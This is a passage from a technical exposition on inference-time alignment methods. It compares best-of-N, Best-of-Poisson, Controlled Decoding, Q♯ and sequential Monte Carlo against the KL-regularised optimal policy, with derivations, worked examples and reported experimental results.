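which is exact for continuous, untied rewards. With N = 10, a response of median quality becomes 0.02 times as likely as under the reference policy, one at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and one at the very top 10 times as likely. No response can become more than N times as likely.

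### The reward that best-of-N optimises

The factor N F^(N−1) equals exp((N−1) log F) divided by 1/N. Best-of-N is therefore the optimal policy for a different reward,

r̃(y) = β (N−1) log F(y),

with a normalising constant of 1/N. Anil and colleagues derive this as a special case of their result on acceptance rules. (Their text prints the factor as N, but their general formula gives N − 1.)

Any policy π is the optimal policy for the reward β log(π/π_ref), a fact *InfAlign* (2024) uses in a proof, so being optimal for some reward does not set best-of-N apart. How close best-of-N comes to π* depends on how closely the reshaped reward r̃ resembles the original reward r.

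The rewards that make best-of-N optimal can differ a good deal from the original rewards. For responses A, B and C, the original rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, while those that make best-of-14 optimal at β = 0.25 are 0, 1.32 and 1.74, up to a constant. The step from A to B is more than twice its original size and the step from B to C is slightly smaller than it was, which is why A almost disappears under best-of-14.

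Best-of-N ignores the distances between rewards, so no choice of N can match π* in general. At β = 0.25, B's probability under π* is 0.35 with its reward of 0.5, but would be 0.10 with a reward of 0.1 and 0.73 with a reward of 0.9. Best-of-14 would return B with probability 0.481 in all three cases.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar identify exactly when the two policies agree for untied rewards and N of at least 2. There must be a maximum reward b, and the probability that a reference response scores at most l must be

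exp( (l − b) / (β(N−1)) ) for every l ≤ b.

For best-of-N to sample exactly from π*, the amount by which responses fall short of the maximum reward b must follow an exponential distribution with mean β(N−1). The reshaped reward is then r̃ = r − b, which differs from r only by a constant. If responses fall short by 1 on average, best-of-5 samples exactly from π* at β = 0.25, and larger N matches smaller β. Rejection sampling for the same target would also take five draws on average, but the number would vary, and the developer would need to know b.

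The theorem requires a continuous range of rewards, but best-of-N also stays close to π* with discrete rewards when there are many responses. Balasundaram and Rameshwar consider d equally likely responses whose rewards follow the same logarithmic pattern. For N of at least 4, the divergence of best-of-N from π* is about N/(8(N−2)d²) nats. With N = 10 and d = 100, this is 0.000016 nats.

Rewards of 0 or 1 are another case of exact agreement. Both policies leave the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged, and likewise those of incorrect answers, so they can differ only in how often they succeed. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − (1−p)^N, and it equals π* when

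exp(1/β) = (1 − (1−p)^N) / ( p (1−p)^(N−1) ).

For N = 100, this gives β = 0.194 on a prompt with p = 0.01 and β = 0.079 on a prompt with p = 0.1. A fixed N therefore corresponds to stronger optimisation on the easier prompt.

### The KL divergence from the reference policy

For untied rewards, the quantile of a reference response is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the quantile u of the best of N responses has density N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of log N + (N−1) log u under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/N,

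KL(P_N || π_ref) = log N − (N−1)/N.

The formula log N − (N − 1)/N gives a KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the reference policy of 0.19 nats for N = 2, 1.71 for N = 14 and 3.62 for N = 100. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound when responses are discrete, though many papers use it as the exact divergence for language models.

To see why, we can generate each response by drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Each possible response is assigned an interval as wide as its reference probability, and the intervals are arranged in increasing order of reward. Best-of-N draws N numbers and returns the response whose interval contains the largest. The formula gives the KL divergence between the distribution of that largest number and the uniform distribution. Keeping only the interval discards information, which can never increase a KL divergence,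 so the divergence for the response is at most the formula's value.

The bound can be far higher than the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely responses with rewards of 0 and 1. The true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, but the bound grows without limit as N increases. In the three-response example, best-of-14 has a divergence of 1.48 nats and a bound of 1.71, and best-of-100 has a divergence of 2.95 and a bound of 3.62.

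The formula's error depends on how likely the same response is to appear twice among the N draws. If no response has a reference probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ, which is usually negligible for a hundred draws of a long answer. If the top-scoring response has probability ε and Nε is large, the error grows roughly like log(Nε). Beirami and colleagues tested prompts from the Alpaca dataset with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For prompts with very predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 draws.

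They also propose a better estimate, which uses the reference probability ε of the response that best-of-N returns. With q = (1−ε)^N, the estimate is

q ( log N + (N−1) log(1−ε) − (N−1)/N ) + (1−q) log( (1−q)/ε ).

For best-of-14 in the example, this estimate averages 1.50 nats, close to the true divergence of 1.48. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average is never below the true divergence. They have no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

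Studies that used the old formula overstated how far best-of-N moves from the reference policy, so its trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as they reported.

### The win rate

The win rate is the probability that a policy's response scores higher than an independent reference response, with a tie counting as half a win. If no rewards tie, the win rate of best-of-N is N/(N+1). The N candidates and the opposing response are N + 1 draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score highest, and best-of-N wins whenever the highest is one of its N candidates. The win rate is 80% at N = 4 and 99% at N = 100.

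Ties lower the best-of-N win rate. Beirami and colleagues prove that it never exceeds N/(N+1), and that for large N the gap between this bound and the actual rate approaches half the reference probability of the top-scoring response. In the three-response example, best-of-14 wins 89.9% of the time, below the bound of 93.3%, and no policy can win more than 97.5% of the time. These rates use the reward model as the judge, so people might prefer the best-of-N response less often.

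If no two responses have the same reward, the divergence and the win rate depend only on N, so best-of-N moves equally far from the reference policy on every prompt. With a fixed β, how far π* moves also depends on how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on one prompt and from 0 to 0.01 on another. At β = 0.1, π* moves 1.30 nats on the first prompt and 0.0004 nats on the second, where the responses are almost equally good. Best-of-9 moves 1.31 nats on both.

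### Comparison with the best possible win rate

Gui and colleagues ask which policy has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. For untied rewards, the win rate of a policy is the average of F over its responses. Maximising it with a KL penalty is therefore the original RLHF problem with the reward replaced by its quantile, and the solution is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(c F(y)) × c / (e^c − 1),

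where a larger c allows a larger divergence. This is the optimal policy for the quantile rewards of Matrenok and colleagues, with β = 1/c. Solving for the c that gives the same divergence as best-of-N allows a direct comparison.

| N | KL divergence of both policies, in nats | Win rate of best-of-N | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
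| 14 | 1.710 | 93.33% | 93.35% |
| 100 | 3.615 | 99.01% | 99.01% |

The difference in win rate is less than one percentage point at N = 2 and shrinks as N grows. Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-N is essentially optimal for win rate against KL divergence. In their dialogue experiments with N = 8, best-of-N and a model trained to imitate it changed response length very little, while models trained with other methods needed larger changes to reach comparable win rates. Response lengths varied widely in ways that the estimated KL divergences did not reflect. They argue that this gives best-of-N a further advantage, because it limits the divergence without having to estimate it.

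Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, come even closer to the same target by making N random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates k + 1 responses and returns the best. The quantile u of the returned response then has density

(μu + 1) e^(μ(u−1)).

The optimal policy's density is proportional to e^(cu), so Best-of-Poisson's density differs from it mainly by the slowly changing factor μu + 1. Khalaf and colleagues report that when μ and c give the same expected quantile, the two policies' KL divergences from the reference policy differ by at most 0.007 nats, but evaluating their formulas gives a maximum of about 0.0007 nats. Because the expected rewards match, this difference is also the KL divergence between Best-of-Poisson and the optimal policy. For best-of-N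 with a fixed N, the corresponding divergence peaks at 0.023 nats, when N = 3. Best-of-Poisson also allows finer adjustment, since μ can take any positive value, but the number of draws varies from one answer to the next.

Both results assume that rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. Khalaf and colleagues argue that this assumption loses little generality because a developer can convert any reward to its quantile. The conversion doesn't affect best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson, which use only the ranking, but it does change π*. In the three-response example, Best-of-Poisson with an average of 14.5 draws returns C as often as π* does for the original rewards, but it returns A with probability 0.012, compared with 0.133 for π*.

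Best-of-N uses its divergence efficiently but its draws less so. Beirami and colleagues compare it with drawing until a response passes a reward threshold. If a fraction w of reference responses pass, the threshold method takes 1/w draws on average, wins with probability 1 − w/2 and has a KL divergence of log(1/w) from the reference policy. With an average of 14 draws, it wins 96.4% of the time, compared with 93.3% for best-of-14, but its divergence is 2.64 nats instead of 1.71. At the same divergence as best-of-14, the threshold method wins 91.0% of the time and needs only 5.5 draws on average.

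### Equivalence for long responses

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) make the main theoretical case for using best-of-N as a substitute for π* under the original reward. They assume that the reference policy draws each token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. For responses of m tokens, they limit both policies to a KL divergence of mδ from the reference policy, and set N = exp(mδ) so that best-of-N stays within this limit. They prove that as m grows, the divergence of best-of-N from π*, divided by m, tends to zero.

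The proof first shows that best-of-N almost always returns a response whose token frequencies are close to those of π*, so the two policies have nearly the same reward per token. A second result shows that if a policy moves no further from π_ref than π* does, and its expected reward is within ε of that of π*, then its divergence from π* is at most ε/β. The per-token equivalence that Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove for Markov text extends this result.

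The conclusion is weaker than it may sound because it divides the divergence by the length. Suppose each token's reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a response has 100 tokens and β = 1. The total reward under π* then has mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The matching N is e^50, and the best of that many responses has a mean reward of about 97 with a standard deviation of only 1.3. The divergence is only about 1.7 nats, or 0.017 per token, but the total variation distance is roughly three quarters, because π* often produces rewards that best-of-N almost never does. As responses get longer, the standard deviation grows under π* but not under best-of-N, so the total variation distance approaches 1, its maximum, even as the divergence per token approaches zero.

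Yang and colleagues also give a small example of how the policies differ. With two tokens per response and N = 2, the highest-reward token appears in each position 33.4% of the time. Under best-of-2 it fills both positions 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% if the positions were independent, as they are under π*.

The theorems also concern an N far larger than anyone uses. If the tokens are A, B and C and β = 0.25, δ is 1.106 nats and a 100-token response requires about 10^48 draws. Fixing N at a practical value such as 16 makes the result trivial, because the total divergence from the reference policy is at most log 16 = 2.8 nats at any length. The divergence per token therefore approaches zero as the response gets longer, and by that measure even the reference policy becomes equivalent to best-of-16.

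Yang and colleagues tested practical values of N numerically, using single draws from a list of options. They generated the reference probabilities at random and set each reward to the logarithm of a random probability. With more than 1,000 options, the divergence of best-of-N from the optimal policy never exceeded 0.01 nats for N up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 options, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The choice of rewards may have favoured best-of-N. If the random probabilities were generated by normalising uniform random numbers, a common method, their logarithms would have almost exactly the exponential pattern for which best-of-N equals π*.

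### Where best-of-N and the optimal policy differ

In the three-response example with β = 0.25, best-of-N is closest to π* when N = 14. The last column gives KL(policy || π*).

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Win rate | KL from the reference policy | Divergence from π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* | 0.133, 0.350, 0.517 | 0.692 | 84.0% | 1.106 | 0 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.028, 0.570, 0.401 | 0.687 | 87.2% | 1.216 | 0.133 |
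| Best-of-14 | 0.007, 0.481, 0.512 | 0.753 | 89.9% | 1.475 | 0.128 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.000, 0.006, 0.994 | 0.997 | 97.4% | 2.950 | 0.625 |

Best-of-14 returns C almost exactly as often as π*, but it returns A about a twentieth as often. Its objective value is 0.384, compared with the optimal 0.416. Drawing more responses makes the match worse, because best-of-N moves towards always returning C.

Best-of-10 has almost the same expected reward as π*, but its probability for B is 0.22 too high, so matching the expected reward is not enough to match the distribution. The result of Yang and colleagues also requires the policy to stay within the same KL divergence, which best-of-10 exceeds by 0.11 nats. Even when both conditions hold, the bound of ε/β is weak for small β. At β = 0.01, a reward difference of 0.01 allows a divergence of 1 nat.

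Best-of-14 achieves a fairly high expected reward for its KL divergence from the reference policy, which is 1.475 nats. The optimal policy for β = 0.21 has the same divergence and an expected reward of 0.777, which is 0.024 higher than that of best-of-14. Best-of-14 is closer to optimal on win rate. Its win rate is 89.9%, the highest possible at this divergence is also 89.9%, and the policy that achieves this maximum has the same probabilities as best-of-14 to three decimal places. The match is less close at N = 3, where the probabilities differ by up to 0.016.

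The loss in expected reward can be much larger. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three responses, which have reference probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The second response is only slightly better than the first, but best-of-10 returns it 54% of the time. Best-of-10 has an expected reward of 0.419, while a policy of the form of π* could reach 0.534 at the same divergence. That policy returns the second response only 13% of the time and gives most of its probability to the third. The paper finds that best-of-N stays clearly below the best achievable reward until N is about 50.

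Having just three responses only partly explains why best-of-N differs from π*. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, rewards under π* at β = 1/3 have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-N needs about 450 draws to reach the same mean, and its rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.37. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 5.1 nats, compared with 4.5 for π*, and its divergence from π* is about 0.6 nats.

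### When best-of-N is a sensible substitute

Best-of-N is a good choice when a developer wants a response that usually beats the reference policy's and trusts the ranking of rewards more than their sizes. Its win rate is close to the best possible for how far it moves from the reference policy, and the developer doesn't have to choose a β on an arbitrary scale. Best-of-N also works well when the reward is a correctness check. It then samples exactly from π* for some β, which can vary by prompt, but stopping at the first correct answer gives the same distribution with fewer draws.

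The divergence must also be modest. Best-of-N diverges from the reference policy by about log N − 1 nats when N is large, so a divergence of 3 nats takes about 55 draws, 5 nats about 400 and 10 nats about 60,000. A larger N also selects more strongly for responses that the reward model scores too highly. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proposes choosing N from data. One of its rules picks the N with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over the reference policy, and uses N = 1 if the data support no improvement. Where N draws per answer take too much compute, a developer can train a model to imitate best-of-N and generate once per answer.

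Best-of-N is a poor substitute for π* when the sizes of the rewards matter, for example when one response is slightly better than the usual answer and another is far better. It is also unsuitable when the application needs the probabilities of π*, for instance to represent uncertainty or to keep a known share of lower-scoring responses. In both cases, soft best-of-N or Metropolis–Hastings can use the same draws and scores, and with enough draws they approach π*, which best-of-N generally does not. With a short list of possible answers, calculating π* exactly takes less compute than any of these methods. For long responses whose quality builds up token by token, the number of complete draws needed for a given improvement per token grows exponentially with length.

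## Guiding generation token by token

A sampler that adjusts each token as the model generates it can avoid the exponential number of draws that whole-response methods need for long texts. The optimal policy factorises exactly over tokens, so such a sampler can draw from π* itself if it can compute how promising each partial response is.

### The optimal policy for the next token

Let s be a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens generated so far, and let sv be the same prefix with token v added. The soft value of s is

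U(s) = β log( average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions of s ).

The soft value of a complete response is its reward, because the average covers only that response. Before the first token, the average covers every response, so the soft value is β log Z.

To find the probability that a response from π* begins with s, add up π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z over all responses y that begin with s. The total is π_ref(s) exp(U(s)/β)/Z. The same formula holds for sv, and dividing one by the other removes Z:

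π*(v|s) = π_ref(v|s) exp( (U(sv) − U(s)) / β ).

These probabilities add up to one over the vocabulary, which gives a backward recursion:

exp(U(s)/β) = Σ_v π_ref(v|s) exp(U(sv)/β).

The recursion starts from the rewards of complete responses and works back to the prompt. It was quick for Markov text because prefixes ending in the same state shared their continuations, but in a general language model every prefix needs its own soft value.

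Once the soft values are known, sampling takes little computation. For each token, a program multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(U(sv)/β) and rescales them to sum to one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token response takes 5 million terms instead of about 10^470. But computing the soft values still requires summing over responses, because each value averages over all completions of a prefix.

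Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Q♯* that the soft value is also the best objective value any policy can reach from s onwards. The KL divergence between two policies over whole responses is the sum of their expected divergences at each token, a decomposition that *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) also uses. Generating the rest of a response is therefore a smaller version of the original problem, with U(s) in place of β log Z. U(s) is never below the average reward of the reference completions. If their rewards vary little compared with β, U(s) is close to that average plus the variance divided by 2β. A chance of an unusually good ending makes a prefix more valuable, because π* will make that ending more likely.

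### The error of using only immediate rewards

When a reward arrives in parts, multiplying each token's reference probability by the exponential of its immediate reward and renormalising ignores later rewards. In the two-state example from the section on exact computation, where each step that ends in state 2 earns a reward of 1, this rule raises the probability of moving to state 2 on the first step from 0.1 to only 0.232.

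The soft values are 0.445 at the start, 0.159 after a first step to state 1 and 1.620 after a first step to state 2. The correct probability of a first step to state 2 is therefore 0.1 × exp(1.620 − 0.445) = 0.324. The extra 0.620 in the value of 1.620 comes from the next step, which is more likely to earn a reward from state 2.

In a two-step text, the error produces a divergence of only 0.020 nats from π*. But a long text sampled with the immediate-reward rule is in state 2 only 46% of the time, compared with 76% under the optimal policy. The rule does even worse with a reward model that scores only complete responses. No token before the last has an immediate reward, so the rule would sample every earlier token from the reference policy.

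### The cost of estimating soft values directly

A developer could estimate U(sv) by sampling several completions of sv from the reference policy and averaging exp(r/β) over them. With ten completions for each of 20 candidate tokens at every step, a 100-token response requires 20,000 completions averaging about 50 tokens each, or about a million generated tokens. Ten completions may still include none of the rare good endings that dominate the average, which is the same difficulty as in estimating Z.

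*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) scores only the k most probable tokens under the reference policy, to avoid evaluating the whole vocabulary. All other tokens then have zero probability, even if their completions would be good.

Rejection sampling at each token avoids this truncation. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that draws a token from the reference policy and accepts it with probability proportional to exp((U(sv) − U(s))/β). With exact soft values, its output follows π*. For a response of 20 independent tokens, each A, B or C as in the running example, with β = 0.25, it takes about 10.3 draws per token, or 206 in total. Rejection sampling of whole responses would take about 2 × 10^20 draws. Both methods need exact values or a known maximum reward, and for real text the soft values have to come from a trained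 network.

### Controlled Decoding

Controlled Decoding also guides a frozen language model with a value for each prefix, but it uses a different value. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a network called a prefix scorer to predict E(s), the average reward of the reference policy's completions of s. One way to train it is to generate responses from the reference policy and fit the score of every prefix to the final reward. The next token then follows

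π(v|s) ∝ π_ref(v|s) exp(E(sv)/β).

This is the exact solution to a one-token problem. At each prefix, it maximises the expected final reward minus β times the next-token divergence, assuming the reference policy will write the rest. But the method will guide the later tokens too, and π* accounts for this. Mudgal and colleagues note that their tokenwise formulation is more restrictive than RLHF's whole-response objective, and their proof of optimality applies to the tokenwise problem.

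The two rules agree if U(sv) − E(sv) is the same for every candidate token. This holds, for example, when tokens are independent and the total reward is the sum of per-token rewards. The rules differ when some tokens leave the final reward more uncertain than others.

Zhou and colleagues construct a simple case in which choosing "left" first always leads to a reward of 0.1. After "right", the reference policy gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, so the average reward there is only 0.05. The table is for a reference policy that makes the first choice with equal probabilities.

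| β | Chance of "right" under Controlled Decoding | Chance of "right" under π* | Expected reward of Controlled Decoding | Expected reward of π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.712 | 0.389 | 0.557 |
| 0.1 | 0.378 | 0.998 | 0.439 | 0.997 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.106 | 1.000 |

Lowering β eventually makes Controlled Decoding worse, because it becomes nearly certain to choose "left". Zhou and colleagues also state that π* can achieve its higher reward with a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy, but their limit for π* omits the second choice, which adds log 20. If the reference policy is equally likely to choose "left" or "right", the divergence approaches 3.69 nats for π* and 0.69 for Controlled Decoding as β approaches zero. Controlled Decoding has the larger limit only if the reference policy chooses "left" less than a twentieth as often as "right".

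With a correctness reward, Controlled Decoding can change token probabilities too little or too much. Suppose two tokens are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.1. If they lead to a correct answer 2% and 4% of the time, π* makes the second twice as likely as the first, but Controlled Decoding makes it only 1.2 times as likely. If the success rates are 20% and 90%, π* makes the second token 4.5 times as likely, but Controlled Decoding makes it about 1,100 times as likely. The second error moves the policy far from the reference for little benefit, since π* can still reach a correct answer after choosing the weaker token.

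Mudgal and colleagues also propose a blockwise version, which draws K continuations of M tokens, keeps the one with the highest prefix score and repeats. It does not aim to solve the whole-response problem either. In their experiments it reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates, and a user could start reading after the first block. Each selection adds to the divergence. With K = 4 and ten blocks, their upper bound on the divergence is 6.4 nats, compared with 0.64 for choosing once among four complete responses.

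### Learning the soft value

Zhou and colleagues train a network to predict the distribution of rewards that the reference policy would obtain from a prefix, and compute the soft value from that distribution. For a correctness reward, the network predicts only the success probability p, and the soft value is β log(1 − p + p exp(1/β)). The distribution does not depend on β, so the same network works for any β.

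Q♯ collects training data in rounds. The current guided policy writes the start of a response, the reference policy finishes it, and the network learns to predict the reward. The network therefore trains on prefixes that guidance will produce, which may be rare under the reference policy. The prediction target stays fixed during training because the reference policy always writes the completions.

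In the main experiments, a 1-billion-parameter value network guided 8-billion-parameter language models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one response and KL divergences in nats. MATH contains competition problems, which are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Dataset and model | Reference | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
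| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ solved 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points more problems than Controlled Decoding, with less than half the divergence. The lower divergence fits the calculation above, in which expected values exaggerate large differences in success rates. Q♯ also differs from the published Controlled Decoding in its loss function and data collection, which may explain some of the improvement. The same small value network raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%.

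These policies are still far from π*. At β = 0.1, if the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time, π* would solve it 99.96% of the time. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the most common answer among eight reference responses was correct for 85.8% of problems, so at least one of the eight was correct on each of those problems. At this β, the accuracy of π* is at least roughly the chance that one or more of eight reference responses is correct, which puts it at about 86% or higher. Q♯ reached only 78.4%, so its learned values must contain substantial errors.

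Using the same network to choose among whole responses was also more accurate than using it to guide one response. Picking the best of eight responses from the reference model gave 85.9% accuracy on GSM8K with Llama 3 and 54.0% on MATH with Llama 3.1. This requires generating eight times as many responses, but guidance also adds computation, because scoring 20 candidates per token with a 1-billion-parameter network takes more arithmetic than generating the token with an 8-billion-parameter model.

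A second test used star-shaped graphs, in which a model had to find the path from the centre to a given end point. The pretrained model had learned to pick a path at random. Q♯ and Controlled Decoding both came close to perfect accuracy, while three methods that change the model's weights failed. Because both guidance methods succeeded, the test supports guiding generation with learned values but doesn't show that soft values work better than other learned values.

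Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, describe another way to learn these values, which is to train a classifier to distinguish prefixes of π* responses from prefixes of reference responses. Since π*(s)/π_ref(s) equals exp(U(s)/β)/Z, a perfect classifier gives the soft value U(s) up to a constant. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that fitting every token's probability requires a soft value at every prefix, whereas fitting the probabilities of whole responses requires only their rewards and the constant for the prompt.

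### How errors accumulate along a response

A guided sampler that follows one response to the end never corrects an earlier mistake. Zhu and Lu measure errors in the learned soft values by checking how closely they satisfy the backward recursion. For the exact soft value U, exp(U(s)/β) equals the average of exp(U(s′)/β), where s′ is the prefix s extended by one token sampled from the reference policy. If the learned values satisfy this equality to within a factor of 1 + ε at every prefix, then after t tokens the total variation distance between the guided sampler and its target is at most 2tε.

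For 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the distance is at most 0.2. At β = 0.1, this ε requires the learned values to satisfy the recursion to within 0.0001 in units of reward, and a smaller β makes the requirement stricter. At ε = 0.005 the bound reaches 1 and gives no information. Because it is only an upper bound, it does not establish Zhu and Lu's conclusion that unaided guidance cannot be accurate above such a threshold. For example, if Û is wrong by the same amount for every candidate token, the token probabilities are still correct.

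The lower bound is stronger evidence of a real limit. In the worst case, any sampler that can only draw next steps from the reference policy and look up learned values needs a running time of at least the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) for T steps. With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 570 for 100 steps and more than 10^27 for 1,000. It grows exponentially with T unless ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

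Sequential Monte Carlo uses many partial responses, called particles, to correct for imperfect values. It repeatedly copies promising particles and drops unpromising ones. The basic version that Golowich and colleagues analyse works as follows, with N particles that all start from the prompt:

1. Extend each particle s by one token v drawn from the reference policy.
2. Give the extended particle the weight exp((Û(sv) − Û(s))/β). At the last token, use the true reward in place of Û(sv).
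3. Draw N new particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete, and return one of the particles drawn in the final round.

Without step 3, each response's final weight would be the product of its weights along the way. The intermediate values cancel in that product, leaving exp((r − Û(prompt))/β), which is proportional to the weight in soft best-of-N. The learned values therefore affect which prefixes survive but not the target the procedure approaches as N grows. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) makes the same point about intermediate scores, which change the variance of the weights but not the target. The exact soft values minimise that variance.

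In one round of the two-state example with exact values and four particles, there is a 29% chance that three particles move to state 1 and one moves to state 2. In that case, the weights are 0.751 for each of the three and 3.240 for the fourth. The fourth particle has 59% of the total weight, so on average 2.4 of the four new particles are copies of it, and all four are copies of it 12% of the time.

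In 66% of first rounds, no particle reaches state 2, and copying the existing particles cannot then produce one that does. Averaged over all cases, a new particle is in state 2 with probability 0.215, compared with 0.1 under the reference policy and 0.324 under π*. If the program applied the same exact values directly to the token probabilities, a single response would have the correct probability.

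A sampler can combine the two methods by drawing tokens from the guided distribution instead of the reference policy. Each particle's weight then becomes the sum of π_ref(v|s) exp(Û(sv)/β) over the vocabulary, divided by exp(Û(s)/β). If the values are exact, every weight is 1 and no correction is needed. However, the sampler has to evaluate Û(sv) for every token v in the vocabulary.

Many programs resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, as does the algorithm in *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026). Until then, they keep multiplying each particle's weights together. Waiting avoids discarding particles at random when their weights are nearly equal.

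### How many particles the proofs require

Golowich and colleagues bound the total variation distance from π* by

√(C_act/N) × ( H + sum of the value errors at steps 1 to H − 1 ),

where H is the number of steps and C_act is the largest factor by which π* raises a token's probability over the reference policy. The error at each step is the square root of a chi-squared divergence between the correct distribution of prefixes and the one that Û implies. This is a kind of average, so a few badly misjudged prefixes need not ruin the result.

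For the response with 20 independent tokens, C_act is 10.3. With exact values, about 17,000 particles guarantee a distance of at most one half, whereas even the best way of choosing among complete responses needed roughly 4 billion draws for that accuracy. The number of particles in the bound grows quadratically with the response's length rather than exponentially.

Zhu and Lu prove that N = L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ) particles are enough for a distance of δ, where L bounds the factor by which exp(Û/β) can rise or fall in one step. For L = 2, T = 100 steps and δ = 0.1, N is about 58,000 at ε = 0.001, 12 million at ε = 0.01 and 10^29 at ε = 0.1. L can also be large when β is small. With correctness rewards and β = 0.1, a single wrong step can reduce exp(U/β) by a factor of up to 22,000, and the formula raises this to the sixth power. The formula gives a sufficient number of particles, so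 fewer may work in practice.

Golowich and colleagues prove that sequential Monte Carlo can need on the order of √H particles even with perfect values, although a single guided response would be exact. This happens because the particles share a fixed total weight, so raising one particle's weight lowers the others'. Their modified algorithm avoids this problem. It picks a surviving prefix at random, extends it with a token from the reference policy, and accepts the result with probability proportional to exp((Û(sv) − Û(s))/β), repeating until it has N acceptances. With perfect values, this has no error for any N.

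They also prove that when the values are wrong by a constant factor, any method that selects particles without looking ahead needs at least log H/(4 log log H) particles to succeed, once H is large enough. At H = 1,000 this formula gives only 0.9, so the bound is of theoretical interest but doesn't constrain texts of ordinary length.

Zhu and Lu analyse an alternative that generates one guided response at a time and uses a Metropolis–Hastings test to decide whether the new response replaces the previous one. When ε is on the order of 1/T, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/δ), whereas their particle bound grows with 1/δ.

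### What experiments measured

To compare sampling errors with the theory, Golowich and colleagues needed a target they could sample from directly. They gave a small language model one prompt to define the reference policy and another to define the target. The ratio of the model's probabilities under the two prompts gave exact prefix values, which they could distort by known amounts. With 32 particles, the sampling error was higher when the values were less accurate and when the text produced under the two prompts differed more. With 2 to 128 particles, resampling gave lower errors than either best-of-N or weighting without resampling. The error measure compared only average token log probabilities, so the distributions could differ even when the error was low.

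They then tested mathematics problems with a small Qwen2.5 model and a 7-billion-parameter model that scores partial solutions. With 32 particles, sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the large majority of MATH500 problems. Both methods generated the same number of responses, but sequential Monte Carlo used more computation because the larger scoring model also had to evaluate partial solutions.

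In this test on ten problems, settings with worse value estimates, whose implied distribution was further from the correct one, often led to more accurate answers. Golowich and colleagues suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also lose some correct ones. That would harm a sampler that has to reproduce π*, but it helps a developer who needs only one correct answer.

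Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, applied the procedure to agents that act in simulated environments. They ran 15 trajectories per task and returned the one with the highest reward, so they too were searching rather than sampling from π*. Their value network learned average future reward, a simpler substitute for the soft value. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Task and agent | Best-of-15 | Sequential Monte Carlo with 15 trajectories |
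|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, Llama 3.2 11B | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| Online shopping, GPT-5.1 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| Science experiments, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| Science experiments, GPT-5.1 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Crafting game, Llama 3.2 11B | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| Crafting game, GPT-5.1 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

The last row shows a loss. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 already solved most crafting tasks in a few confident steps, so the value network had little variety to learn from. The network then removed some trajectories that would have succeeded. Best-of-15 avoids this error because it lets every trajectory finish.

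### When particles share one ancestor

Removing a good prefix is permanent, and repeated copying reduces variety even when the values are accurate. With 32 equally weighted particles, two new particles have different parents with probability 31/32. After 100 rounds of resampling, two particles have only a 4% chance of descending from different particles in the first round. The final responses may then differ only in their last sentences.

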